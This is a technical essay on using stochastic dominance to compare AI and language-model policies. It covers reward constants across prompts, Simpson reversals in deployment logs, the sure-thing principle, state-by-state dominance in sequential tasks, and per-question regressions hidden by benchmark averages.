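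How much of the reward stays undetermined depends on what annotators compare. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies comparisons between whole trajectories (an agent's sequences of states and actions), including trajectories that start in different states. With unlimited data and Bradley–Terry noise, these comparisons determine the total reward of every possible trajectory up to one shared constant. This constant doesn't affect dominance, because it shifts every reward in the pool by the same amount. Language-model annotators rarely compare an answer to one prompt with an answer to another, so their data leave a separate constant undetermined for each prompt.

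Training does not reveal the constants c(x) either. Under the usual penalty, the best policy rescales its probabilities within each prompt, as explained in the previous section, which cancels c(x). A developer can therefore train a good model without noticing that the reward levels differ arbitrarily between prompts.

Adding a constant c(x) to every score for a prompt doesn't affect conditional dominance, because it shifts both policies' curves for that prompt sideways by the same amount. The gap between the curves takes the same values at shifted thresholds, so its sign doesn't change. Pooled dominance is affected because it adds up gaps from different contexts at the same threshold. In the running example, the new policy dominated in the pool. Suppose we add 10 to every score in group B, for both policies. All of group A's scores are then at or below 10, along with the scores of B's worst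 answers. At that threshold, the new policy's cumulative probability is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, and the reference's is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92. The new policy therefore no longer dominates in the pool, although the answers and all preference comparisons within each group are unchanged.

A much smaller constant has the same effect. If B's scores rise by any amount, there is a threshold with every score except B's top score at or below it. The new policy has 0.99 of its scores at or below that threshold, against 0.97 for the reference. If B's scores fall by any amount, there is a threshold with only B's wrong answers at or below it, and the shares are 0.05 for the new policy and 0.02 for the reference. In this example, pooled dominance holds only if the levels in the two groups match exactly.

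Pooled dominance thus becomes groupwise dominance when the constants separate the groups' scores so far that their ranges no longer overlap, because each threshold then compares the policies within a single group. It approaches a comparison of means when the constants spread many similar contexts smoothly over a wide range, as the Laplace baselines do. Two reward models could fit every comparison equally well, one with constants of 0 and the other with Laplace constants at b = 100, but the +12/−10 policy would fail pooled dominance under the first and pass under the second.

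### Choosing a policy before the context is known

There is nevertheless an argument that a chooser who does not know the next context should look only at the pool. It has four premises:

1. The developer must choose one policy for all contexts before learning which context comes next.
2. The developer knows the context mix, and the choice of policy does not change it.
3. Equal rewards are equally good in every context, so only the probability of each reward matters.
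4. Nobody should choose an option that another available option stochastically dominates.

So the developer should not keep the reference if the new policy strictly dominates it when contexts are pooled, even if the new policy does not dominate it in any single context.

Tarsney develops a version of this argument for choices in general. In his example, a young person choosing a retirement fund cares about her total wealth at 65, which consists of the fund and a background payoff, meaning everything else she will own by then. He assumes that the two add up and that the background payoff is independent of her choice and of the fund's performance. She should therefore compare distributions of total wealth, and a fund that doesn't dominate another by itself may do so once she includes her other assets. In the language-model case, the baseline reward of the next context corresponds to those other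 assets.

The fourth premise is the least controversial. Tarsney writes that, to his knowledge, no widely discussed normative theory of choice violates it. One argument for it is that any reason for choosing the dominated option can be answered, because however good that option might turn out to be, the dominating option is at least as likely to be that good. He illustrates dominance with two tickets for a fair coin toss, one paying $1 on heads and the other $2 on tails. The tails ticket dominates because it has the same chance of winning and a larger prize. It does worse if the coin lands heads, but someone who doesn't know how the coin will land has no reason to prefer the heads ticket.

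Someone who has seen the coin land heads should take the heads ticket. The argument from ignorance is weaker for AI systems because a policy likewise receives its context before it acts. If the developer can tell group A from group B, they could use the new policy in A and keep the reference in B. In the running example, this combination gives wrong answers in 11% of cases, compared with 14% for the new policy everywhere, and scores 1 or less in 52% of cases, compared with 54%. It dominates the new policy in the pool, so the argument from ignorance supports using the combination. The first premise is more plausible when the developer cannot recognise the relevant contexts, or when running two models costs too much.

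Users may know their context even if the developer does not. A user who knows she is a beginner faces the distribution for beginners, so she can learn little from the pooled distribution about the answers she will get. A later section covers the fairness question of whether gains to other users could justify a loss to her.

### Are rewards comparable across contexts?

The third premise fails for an evaluator who judges each answer against what the old model would have given. In the +12/−10 example, this evaluator considers a drop of 10 points a loss whatever the baseline. Their utility depends on the reward minus the baseline, so it varies with the context, and they may reject the new policy no matter how widely the baselines are spread. The premise is reasonable when the reward is money or running time, because a dollar or a second means the same thing in every context. Whether it holds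 for learned rewards is an empirical question, and the available evidence is mixed.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that reward models' scores differ between prompts much more than human ratings do. They estimated how much of the variation in scores lies between prompts, as opposed to between answers to the same prompt. On HelpSteer2, a dataset of answers with human ratings, this share was 34% to 64% for six open reward models and about zero for the human ratings on the same prompts. On the older HelpSteer dataset, it was 45% to 65% for 18 released scorers and 26% for the human ratings. The researchers also took the score threshold that kept the top 30% of answers in one half of HelpSteer and applied it to HelpSteer2, where it kept 46% to 60% of the answers for five of the six models. Better answers in HelpSteer2 could explain part of this, but treating the threshold as a fixed standard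 of quality would be risky.

The levels still carry some information about quality. The researchers subtracted from each score the average score of separately generated answers to the same prompt, which keeps the ranking within each prompt but removes most of the difference in level between prompts. When they then selected the top 30% of answers across all prompts, the human ratings of the selected answers fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Three of these models had learned only from pairwise preferences, so their loss function didn't require the levels to be informative. The result supports using raw scores to select data, but it only weakly supports pooled dominance, which a small error in one group's level can overturn.

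Developers can collect data that determine the levels. Training a model to predict absolute ratings penalises it when its average score for a prompt differs from the average rating. In matched training runs, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that including this penalty raised the ratings of the selected answers by about 0.12 points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Accuracy within prompts was slightly lower with the penalty (75.3% versus 76.1%), so a benchmark that only compares answers to the same prompt would have ranked the model that was worse at comparisons across prompts higher. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds to the preference data two absolute labels that indicate whether an answer's quality exceeds each of two fixed thresholds. Under the paper's assumption of Gaussian rewards, the probabilities of these labels determine the mean and spread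 of the reward for every answer.

An easier option for a dominance test is to subtract the reference policy's mean reward on each prompt from both policies' scores, which cancels any constant added to a prompt's scores. In the running example, the reference has the same mean in both groups, so this restores the original result after the shift of 10. In the Laplace example, every baseline becomes 0, so the pool contains only the +12/−10 gamble against a certain 0, and the dominance that came from the spread of baselines disappears. The subtraction also discards any real information in the reward levels, including whether the reference's answers were good or bad.

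Subtracting the mean also does not change the units of reward. A one-point difference in Bradley–Terry reward measures how consistently annotators agree on which answer is better, not how much the difference between the answers matters to the user.

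## Simpson reversals when the two policies meet different contexts

The proof that dominance in every context implies dominance in the pool used the same context mix for both policies. If the two policies face different mixes, the new policy can do better in every context and still have the lower pooled score. Statisticians call this a Simpson reversal, after Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951.

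Suppose two coding assistants work on easy and hard tasks, each scored 1 for success and 0 for failure. Dominance in a context then depends only on the assistants' success rates there.

| | Reference | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Success on easy tasks | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Success on hard tasks | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Share of easy tasks | 80% | 40% |
| Pooled success, each policy's own mix | 0.78 | 0.62 |
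| Pooled success if both face 80% easy tasks | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Pooled success if both face 40% easy tasks | 0.54 | 0.62 |

The new policy succeeds more often on both easy and hard tasks, but 60% of its tasks are hard, compared with 20% of the reference's. Its pooled success rate is therefore 0.16 lower. If both policies faced the same mix of tasks, the new policy would have the higher pooled rate, whatever the mix.

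A developer can make this correction by weighting existing records. To match the reference's mix, each of the new policy's easy tasks gets a weight of 0.8/0.4 = 2 and each hard task gets a weight of 0.2/0.6 = 1/3. This works only if the records contain enough tasks of every kind for both policies. If the new policy never received an easy task, its performance on easy tasks can't be estimated this way.

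In general, let w_new(c) and w_ref(c) be the shares of context c that the two policies face. The gap between the pooled curves is

F_new(t) − F_ref(t) = Σ_c w_new(c) D_c(t) + Σ_c [w_new(c) − w_ref(c)] F_ref(t | c).

The first sum is the effect of the policy, and the second is the effect of the mix of contexts. Conditional dominance makes the first sum zero or negative but does not limit the second. In the example, at threshold 0, the first sum is −0.08 and the second is +0.24, so the new policy fails 16 more times per 100 tasks than the reference policy.

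The second sum is zero when the mixes are the same, and also when the reference does equally well in every context. A reversal therefore needs a context that affects both which policy acts and how well it scores. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives the corresponding theorem for two treatments and two groups. It also shows that no reversal can occur, whatever the mixes, if the new policy's success rate in its worst context is higher than the reference's in its best. The example is far from meeting this condition, since the new policy's worst rate is 0.40 and the reference's best is 0.90. If 80% of the reference's tasks are easy, the new policy falls behind overall once easy tasks make up less than about 69% of its own.

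In simulations by Pavlides and Perlman, cited in the encyclopedia, less than 3% of randomly generated tables showed a reversal. That rate may not apply in deployment, where the differences between mixes are seldom random.

### How deployed models come to face different contexts

Users often choose the model themselves. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, give the example of a reader who likes concise prose, picks a model known for it, and then rates its summaries more favourably. Similarly, a programmer might use one assistant for routine edits and another for difficult repositories. The second assistant's record then contains more failures, even if it would do better on both kinds of task.

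A router, which sends each request to one of several models, can make the models' contexts differ even more. A good router sends the hardest requests to the strongest model, which may then have the lowest success rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a close parallel in medicine, the drug-titration paradox. Doctors raise the dose for patients who respond poorly, so in the records higher doses go with weaker effects.

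Retention can change the mix of tasks even without user choice or routing. Suppose 1,000 users have easy tasks and 1,500 have hard ones. Under the reference, 1,250 of the users with hard tasks give up and leave, so 80% of those who remain have easy tasks. The new policy keeps everyone, so only 40% of its users have easy tasks. If each remaining user submits one task, the reference solves 975 of 1,250 and the new policy solves 1,550 of 2,500. The success rate drops from 0.78 to 0.62, although the new policy solves 575 more tasks for the same starting population. Comparing everyone who was present at the start and counting abandoned tasks as failures avoids this error.

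### Correcting for choices that the log does not explain

Re-weighting requires a record of the context that drove the choice. Logs usually contain the prompt, but not the user's taste, skill or patience. Jin and Syrgkanis propose a design for this situation that combines three sources of data:

- a large log, in which users chose the model themselves
- a small experiment, in which chance decides which model answers
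- a simulator, which reruns any model on stored prompts and records its outputs

The experiment measures how good each output is, without bias from users' choices, and the simulator shows which outputs each model would produce. Let r*(x, m) be the average score of output m in context x in the experiment. To find model a's value in context x, the developer generates outputs from a with the simulator and averages their r*(x, m) scores. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that this average equals the mean score the model would earn if the developer assigned it to everyone with context x.

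The proof relies on several assumptions besides random assignment. The simulator must reproduce the model's behaviour in deployment and generate only kinds of output that also occur in the experiment. Scores must mean the same thing in the log, the experiment and deployment. The user's hidden traits must not affect the output except through the recorded context, although they may affect the score. For an average over all contexts, the experiment must also sample contexts from the population of interest.

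This list omits the log because the experiment and the simulator suffice without it. The log reduces estimation error, which matters because the experiment is usually small.

The theorem is about means, but it extends to dominance. If we replace each score with 1 when it is at most t and with 0 otherwise, the mean of the new scores is the probability of scoring at most t. The assumptions cover the whole distribution of scores, so the same argument gives F(t | x) for each model at every threshold t. A developer could then check dominance in each recorded context, averaging over the users who share it.

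Jin and Syrgkanis tested six ways of estimating the scores. One benchmark used 48 news articles, 20 models and one stored summary for each pair of article and model. A language model had rated the summaries for qualities such as faithfulness and clarity. They measured regret, the score lost by recommending the model that the estimate ranks first instead of the best one for the article. With 2,000 log records and 20 experimental labels, the estimate from the experiment alone had a regret of 0.0170 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the best method that used the log had 0.0128. With 200 labels, the experiment-only estimate did better, at 0.0121 against 0.0128. In a second benchmark, on coding tasks, the best method depended on how much of the reward came from fixing the bug.

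These results are weak evidence about real logs, because Jin and Syrgkanis built both the log and the experiment by resampling the stored outputs under rules they chose. In the summary benchmark, the estimate from the log alone did about as well as the best method at 20 labels, so the bias in that log cannot have been very damaging. A log with stronger self-selection could give a much worse recommendation. The design also covers only single-round use. In a conversation, the user's second message depends on the model's first answer, so the model's answers partly determine the later contexts.

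### Which variables to condition on

Splitting the data is not always right. Suppose the numbers in the first table came from a randomised experiment, and the two categories were short and long answers instead of easy and hard tasks. The reference writes short answers 80% of the time and the new policy 40%. The new policy succeeds more often at either length. But both policies received the same mix of requests, so the pooled success rates, 0.78 for the reference and 0.62 for the new policy, show the true effect of replacing the reference with the new policy. The new policy does worse overall because it writes so many long answers, which usually fail, and a comparison within each length would hide this.

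The numbers are identical in the two stories, so the developer could not use a statistical test on them to decide whether to pool. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, credits Lindley and Novick with making this observation in 1981. In one of their examples, the third variable was a patient's gender, which a treatment cannot change, and the split data gave the right answer. In the other, it was a plant's height, which the treatment did affect, and the combined data gave the right answer.

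A developer should generally condition on variables that precede the policy, such as the difficulty of the request, and not on variables that the policy changes, such as the length of the answer. Pearl's back-door criterion makes this rule precise. In a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effects, the conditioning variables must block every path between the policy and the score that begins with an arrow into the policy, because such paths carry associations that the policy did not cause. None of the conditioning variables may be an effect of the policy.

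Timing is a good but imperfect guide to which variables to condition on. Suppose users complain to support if they are impatient or have hard tasks, and impatient users later pick the faster model. Impatience and task difficulty are unrelated among users as a whole, but the patient users who complained must have hard tasks. If the developer compares the models only among complainers, the slower model therefore gets the harder tasks and looks worse than it is. Conditioning on the complaint creates a bias that the pooled data did not have, even though the complaint came before the choice of model.

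A variable that comes after the choice can also belong in the analysis. Users may pick a different model during office hours, when the server that tests their code is also busy and more tests time out. The server's load comes after the choice but isn't caused by it, so it is correct to compare the models at equal load. Random assignment of models avoids both difficulties, because nothing about the user then affects which model answers.

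It can also be useful to split by a variable that a policy changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a study of graduate admissions at Berkeley, where men were more likely than women to be admitted overall, but the researchers found no bias towards men in any single department. Women had applied more often to selective departments. If gender influences where people apply, then department is an effect of gender, and a rule against conditioning on effects would forbid splitting by department. But the researchers used that split to find out whether departments discriminated. A developer may similarly split by answer length to find out which part of a new model needs repair, but should still decide whether to release it based on the comparison that includes the change in length.

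### The sure-thing principle

A developer who finds that the new policy dominates in every context is likely to conclude that it is better overall. This reasoning follows the sure-thing principle, which the statistician Leonard Savage introduced in 1954. If someone would prefer an option if they knew an event had happened, and also if they knew it had not, they should prefer that option without knowing. In Savage's example, a businessman would buy a property if he knew the Democrat would win the next election, and also if he knew the Republican would, so he buys it before the result.

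In 1972 the statistician Colin Blyth used Simpson reversals to argue that the sure-thing principle does not apply to some choices that involve several steps. Pearl (2016) describes Blyth's game in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, and the coding assistants can illustrate it. A player bets on one of the two policies, draws records at random from the log until one by that policy turns up, and wins a dollar if the recorded task succeeded. If the player knew that the final record was an easy task, the new policy would be the better bet, and the same is true for a hard task. Without this knowledge, the reference wins 78% of the time and the new policy 62%, so the player should bet on the reference.

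The principle fails here because the bet affects the event. A player who waits for a record by the reference gets an easy task 80% of the time, while a player who waits for a record by the new policy gets an easy task 40% of the time. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey made the same point by changing Savage's story. In his version, the election is for mayor, and buying the property would help a candidate the businessman dislikes. The businessman might buy after the election whoever had won, and still have good reason not to buy before it.

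Jeffrey restricted the principle to cases in which the event is statistically independent of the choice. Pearl objects that this is too strict because it also rules out data in which people select their own treatment. He requires only that choosing one option rather than another does not change the probability of the event.

The difference between the two restrictions matters for a developer reading a log. Jeffrey's version would not apply there, because task difficulty and choice of model are associated. But if the developer gives the new policy to all users, and this doesn't affect which tasks they bring, Pearl's version does apply, and the new policy will have a higher success rate than the reference. The bettor and the developer should make opposite choices from the same records, because the bettor wins or loses on records that users have already sorted by difficulty, while the developer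 decides which model handles future tasks.

Philosophers and statisticians still disagree about whether Blyth refuted the principle. Malinas (2001), in *Simpson's Paradox*, calls the alleged counterexamples spurious, while Zaffalon and Miranda (2021), in *The Sure Thing*, hold that the principle can fail and is not a law of logic. Pearl counts the game as a counterexample to Savage's original wording. He also reports Blyth's recollection that Savage was concerned at first but later denied it.

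Pearl's condition can also fail if the policy affects how the developer labels contexts. Suppose five tasks have success rates of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3, and the developer calls the first three easy and the other two hard. The averages are 0.8 for easy tasks and 0.3 for hard ones. A new model that rates difficulty differently might move the third task to the hard group. The averages would then rise to 0.9 and 0.4, although the success rate on each task is unchanged. This is known as the Will Rogers phenomenon. Labeling every task once, before either policy runs, avoids it.

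### Dominance at each state of a sequential task

An agent that acts over many steps creates many of its own contexts. A coding agent that opens the right file faces different choices from one that opens the wrong file. The reference policy and the new policy therefore meet different contexts even when both begin with the same task.

We can still compare the policies state by state. The return from a state s is the total reward an agent collects if it starts in s and follows the policy to the end. The new policy dominates at s if its return from s dominates the reference's. Both policies start from s in this comparison, so it doesn't matter how often either would reach s.

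For example, let G be the state in which the agent has found the file with the bug. The reference reaches G half the time and always fixes the bug from there. The new policy reaches G 90% of the time and fixes the bug from there 80% of the time. Both always fail if they don't reach G.

| Start from | Reference | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning of the task | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| State G | 1.00 | 0.80 |
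| Any state reached by missing G | 0 | 0 |

The new policy dominates the reference from the beginning of the task but is worse at G. If we sort finished episodes by whether the agent reached G, the reference is at least as good in both groups and worse in the pool. This is another Simpson reversal, but here the pooled comparison is the correct one for tasks that start at the beginning, because reaching G is an effect of the policy. Users who find the file themselves and then call the agent start at G, so the new policy would serve them worse.

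### A one-step condition for dominance at every state

Checking long sequences of actions under a new policy can take a lot of work, but a simpler condition is sufficient. If, at every state, taking one step with the new policy and then following the reference gives a return that dominates the reference's own, then the new policy dominates the reference at every state.

To prove this, let F_k(t | s) be the probability that the return from s is at most t when the new policy takes the first k steps and the reference takes the rest. F_0 is the reference's curve, and the assumption is that F_1(t | s) ≤ F_0(t | s) for every t and s. Now suppose we have shown that F_k is nowhere above F_(k−1) at any state. Let P(r, s′ | s) be the probability that the new policy's step from s earns reward r and leads to state s′. Then

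F_(k+1)(t | s) = Σ P(r, s′ | s) F_k(t − r | s′)

F_k(t | s) = Σ P(r, s′ | s) F_(k−1)(t − r | s′),

where both sums run over all rewards r and next states s′.

The new policy takes the first step in both lines, so the weights are the same. The earlier proof for a common context mix then applies, with the reward and next state as the context, so F_(k+1) is nowhere above F_k. By induction from the assumption, each additional step by the new policy leaves the curve the same or lower. If every task ends within N steps, F_N is the new policy's own curve, so it is nowhere above F_0.

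The argument requires that both policies choose actions from the current state alone, so that the path to s′ doesn't affect what happens afterwards. With a discount factor γ, t − r becomes (t − r)/γ. For tasks that never end, discounting and bounded rewards make the effect of very late steps shrink to zero, so the inequality also holds in the limit. The same proof works for second-order dominance. For mean returns, the result is the policy improvement theorem of reinforcement learning.

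In the example with state G, if the agent reaches or misses G in one step, the condition holds at the beginning because one step of the new policy followed by the reference succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 50% for the reference. The condition fails at G, where the new policy succeeds 80% of the time and the reference always succeeds. A combined policy that uses the new policy until G and the reference from there on meets the condition at every state. It succeeds 90% of the time from the beginning and always succeeds from G, so it dominates both original policies.

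The one-step condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the new policy starts by writing a test for the bug and always succeeds afterwards. The reference succeeds half the time from the start, but it can't use such a test and always fails if it takes over once the test is written. The new policy dominates the reference both at the start and after the test is written, yet taking its first step and then following the reference always fails. A developer who insisted on the one-step condition would reject this policy and any other whose early steps help only when followed by its own later steps.

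### Constraints on visited states and choices at each state

Researchers have applied second-order dominance to sequential tasks both in pooled form and state by state. Haskell and Jain (2018), in *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes*, use the pooled form. They maximise long-run average reward while requiring per-step rewards, pooled over all the steps the policy takes, to dominate a fixed benchmark distribution Y.

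Their method represents a policy by its occupation measure μ(s, a), the long-run share of steps on which the agent is in state s and takes action a. For every target η in the range of the benchmark Y, the policy's average shortfall below η must not exceed that of Y. The policy's shortfall is Σ μ(s, a) max(0, η − z(s, a)), where z(s, a) is the step reward. Both this shortfall and the average reward are linear in μ, so the problem becomes a linear program, which standard methods solve efficiently. The optimisation also finds a risk-averse utility function, increasing and concave in the step reward, that enforces the constraint by acting like an extra reward.

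If Y is the reference's own pooled distribution, the constraint compares the two policies under different context mixes, because each policy determines how often it visits each state. For example, suppose a robot earns 2 per step on smooth ground under either policy. On rough ground, the reference earns 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the new policy always earns 0. The reference spends half its steps on rough ground, and the new policy spends a tenth of its steps there. Pooled across both kinds of ground, the reference earns 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and the new policy earns 0 with probability 0.1 and 2 with probability 0.9. The new policy satisfies the constraint, and even dominates in the first order, although it is worse on rough ground. That is acceptable if the robot can always avoid rough ground, but not if someone may put it there.

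Pooling step rewards also discards the information about which episode each reward came from. For example, in a ten-step task, one policy might earn 1 on every second step, for a total of 5 in every episode, while another earns 1 on every step in half its episodes and nothing in the rest, for a total of 10 or 0. Both have the same pooled distribution of step rewards, but the first policy's total second-order dominates the other's. Haskell and Jain study processes that run indefinitely, where the long-run distribution of step rewards is a natural thing to constrain. For tasks with a clear end, a constraint on the total return is usually closer to what users care about.

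*Stochastically Dominant Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Martin, Lyskawinski and colleagues, 2020) describes an algorithm that chooses actions state by state. It estimates each action's return distribution, stored as N equally likely values, and picks the action whose distribution dominates all the others in the second order. To compare two actions, it sorts each one's values from lowest to highest and keeps a running total. One action dominates if its running total is never lower than the other's. If one action has values 1, 2, 2, 3 and another has 0, 1, 3, 4, the running totals are 1, 3, 5, 8 and 0, 1, 4, 8, so the first dominates even though the means are equal.

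Often no action dominates all the others, and Martin and colleagues then choose at random among the actions with the highest estimated mean. This suits their aim of breaking ties between equally good actions in favour of the less risky one. But it gives no guarantee relative to a reference policy, because the chosen action may carry a larger risk of a low return than the reference policy does in that state.

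A developer with a reference policy can get that guarantee by making two changes to the method. The first is to estimate each action's return on the assumption that the agent follows the reference afterwards. The second is to have the new policy act as the reference does in any state where no action's return dominates the reference's. If the estimates are accurate, the one-step condition then holds at every state, so the new policy dominates the reference at every state. At G in the earlier example, the new policy would keep the reference's reliable fix. In a task with many states and few clear improvements, it would differ little from the reference.

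## Regressions hidden by average scores in language-model updates

The coding assistants in the earlier sections were invented, but updates to real language models also improve average performance while making it worse in some contexts. When a vendor retires a commercial model, companies that build software on it have to move to its successor. They usually judge the successor by its average score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions.

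### Average accuracy as a test of pooled dominance

Most benchmarks score an answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. With these scores, the gap D_c(0) is the fall in the success rate on question c, so any fall violates conditional dominance on that question. It also violates second-order dominance, because with two outcomes the area under the cumulative distribution function from 0 to 1 equals the failure rate.

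For the same reason, the new model dominates the old one in the pool exactly when its average accuracy is at least as high. Comparing benchmark averages is therefore a complete test of pooled dominance over the benchmark's mix of questions.

### Three upgrades of one commercial model

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured the success rates of three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on each of 900 public questions: 500 on graduate-level knowledge (SuperGPQA), 100 on olympiad mathematics (Omni-MATH hard) and 300 on following instructions (IFBench). Each model answered each question 50 times in separate conversations. For each question, the requests differed only in the model's name.

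A question counts as reliably regressed if its observed success rate falls by at least 20 percentage points and the fall is statistically significant. Xu and Wu tested significance with Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a difference at least this large if both models had the same success rate. They then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged questions to 5%.

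A fall from 50 correct answers to 40 meets both conditions, since its probability under equal success rates is about 0.001. A fall from 40 to 30 is just as large, but its probability is about 0.05, which is above the corrected threshold of roughly 0.01 in these data. Any real drop in a question's success rate violates conditional dominance, so the reliably regressed questions are probably only some of the violations.

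| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in average (points) | Reliably improved | Reliably regressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| 5.5 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| 5.5 to Sol | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| 5.5 to Sol | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
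| 5.4 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| 5.4 to Sol | Omni-MATH hard | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| 5.4 to Sol | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

The average rose in six of the nine rows, and in those rows 4.4% to 8.3% of the questions reliably regressed. The largest share, 8.3%, was in a row where the average rose by only 1.9 points. Where the average fell, up to 10.7% of the questions reliably improved, so a company that rejected the upgrade would have missed those improvements.

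These shares are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models often gave a mix of right and wrong answers. A question that every model always gets right cannot show a change. MMLU-Pro, a widely used benchmark, failed this screening because only 2 of the 30 questions they tried from it were informative.

Losses can also be concentrated in one subject. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, accuracy on the 57 medicine questions in SuperGPQA fell from 71.3% to 68.1%, while the benchmark's average rose. Each model gave 2,850 answers to these questions, so the standard error of the difference is at most about 1.2 points. Groupwise dominance therefore probably fails on this set of questions, though medicine was one of thirteen subjects and 57 questions are too few to represent the whole field. The next upgrade raised accuracy on these questions to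 74.4%.

The size of a measured regression can depend on how the developer scores the answers. IFBench has a strict score and a loose one that allows small differences in formatting. GPT-5.6 Sol was 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 on the strict score and 0.04 points below on the loose one. The full drop would affect a program that reads the answers, though a person reading them would hardly notice it.

### The same question in different surroundings

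A model's success rate on a question also depends on the text around the question. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens (word fragments) of meaningless invented words in front of benchmark questions. They tested eight models on up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks. Each model answered every question 20 times without padding and 20 times with it, using each of ten paddings twice.

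We can treat the model without padding as the reference policy and the same model with padding as the new one. GPT-4.1 averaged 78.0% on MMLU-Pro, and padding changed this by 0.0 points. Its success rate fell by an average of 19.7 points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions, but gains on other questions cancelled these losses. Mistral-Large-3 lost 3.0 points on average on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and 53.2 points on the worst tenth. GPT-5.5 was the steadiest of the models tested without reasoning, losing at most 12.2 points on the worst tenth of any benchmark.

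These figures come from models with reasoning turned off or set to its lowest level. When GPT-4.1 reasoned step by step, its loss on the worst tenth of MMLU-Pro fell from 19.7 to 6.4 points. Invented words are an artificial test, but random web pages and earlier, unrelated questions also changed the answers.

Post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, can raise both average accuracy and this sensitivity. On the older MMLU benchmark, the base model of Gemma 4 12B scored 58.5% and the post-trained version scored 78.5%. With 1,000 tokens of padding this time, the base model lost 24.5 points on the worst tenth and the post-trained version lost 40.7. An update could therefore dominate on every question asked by itself and still do worse on some of them late in a long conversation. Xu and Wu asked each question in a fresh conversation, so their results don't cover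 this case.

### Noise and flawed questions

Some apparent regressions are due to chance, and others come from unclear questions or wrong answer keys. Chance is a problem when each question is asked only once, as is usual. Xu and Wu simulated this practice by drawing one of each model's 50 answers to each question at random. Over the nine rows, 175 questions changed from right to wrong, but only 87 of these had reliably regressed in the full data, and eight had reliably improved. Of the 202 reliable regressions, 115 did not appear as a change from right to wrong in the single draws.

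With 50 answers per question from each model, chance is unlikely to explain the regressions. Xu and Wu pooled the two models' 100 answers to each question, split them at random into two groups of 50 and reran their classification, repeating this 1,000 times. In each of the nine rows, at least 95% of the repetitions produced no reliably changed questions. When they raised the minimum drop from 20 to 25 points, 3.0% to 12.7% of the questions, depending on the row, still counted as regressed.

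*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) applies a similar check to smaller models, comparing Qwen 2.5 7B with Qwen 3 8B on 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions with ten answers per question. The average rose by 2.8 points, while 306 questions reliably improved and 254 reliably deteriorated. However, 254 deteriorations is within the range produced by Cacioli's random shuffles, where the 95th percentile was 299.

Cacioli seems to have swapped all ten answers to a question between versions as a block, which keeps the size of each change and randomises only its direction. If each of the 560 changed questions gets a random direction, the 95th percentile for the number of deteriorations is about 299, which matches the reported figure. Such a shuffle tests whether deteriorations are unusually common among the changes, but it is a weak test of whether the changes themselves are noise. Half of the changed questions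 moved by 90 points or more, which is easy to detect with ten answers.

Flawed questions are harder to rule out. If the answer key is wrong, a model that learns the right answer will seem to regress, and asking 50 times won't correct the error. Xu and Wu report no audit of the answer keys. Zhang and colleagues asked three language models to flag ambiguous or underspecified questions and found that the number of flags barely correlated with the change in GPT-5.4's success rate. They also found that padding affected different questions in different models, with an average correlation between models of 0.00 on MMLU-Pro. A seriously flawed question would probably cause trouble for several models. Sampling noise weakens such correlations, but they estimate that a true correlation of 0.30 would still have appeared as at least 0.22.

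This evidence is indirect because the flags covered unclear wording, not wrong answer keys, and the comparison was between padded and unpadded questions, not model versions. For a particular upgrade, a developer can read the regressed questions, of which there are 25 on IFBench (8.3% of 300).

### Matching a trusted policy on average

Developers sometimes judge an edited policy by how closely its behaviour matches that of a trusted one. *When Aggregate Alignment Misleads* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) tested this approach in a hotel-pricing simulator. The policy is a table that sets a price for each combination of time, rooms left and market conditions, and the reference policy is a fixed pricing rule. Several automatic editors adjusted the table to resemble the reference. The editors had access to how the two policies' prices differed in each of 12 regions of the table, but not to the reference's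 price for a particular situation or to the revenue.

Zhu and Chang measured the pooled distance between two policies by adding up the differences in how often each price occurs. This distance is 0 for identical price mixes and 2 for mixes with no price in common. They evaluated the policies on 5,000 new simulated episodes.

| Policy | Pooled distance from the reference | Revenue per available room |
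|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 108.75 |
| Starting table | 1.153 | 102.75 |
| Edited by tree search | 0.214 | 98.91 |
| Edited by guided search, larger budget | 0.074 | 99.70 |
| Edited by a language model | 0.266 | 108.47 |

The two search methods came closest to the reference's price mix but earned less than the table they started from. A policy can charge the right prices overall but in the wrong situations, such as high prices when demand is low. In a control experiment, Zhu and Chang gave the language model the same reports with the regions shuffled. The pooled distance stayed low, at 0.294, but revenue fell to 94.30.

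Comparing prices within each region did not solve the problem. In the situations that the reference visits, the tree-search policy was again much closer to the reference (a distance of 0.328) than the language model's policy (1.197). Both measures compare actions, and similar actions don't guarantee similar rewards. Even a pooled dominance test on revenue would have rejected the tree-search policy, because its mean is lower than the reference's.

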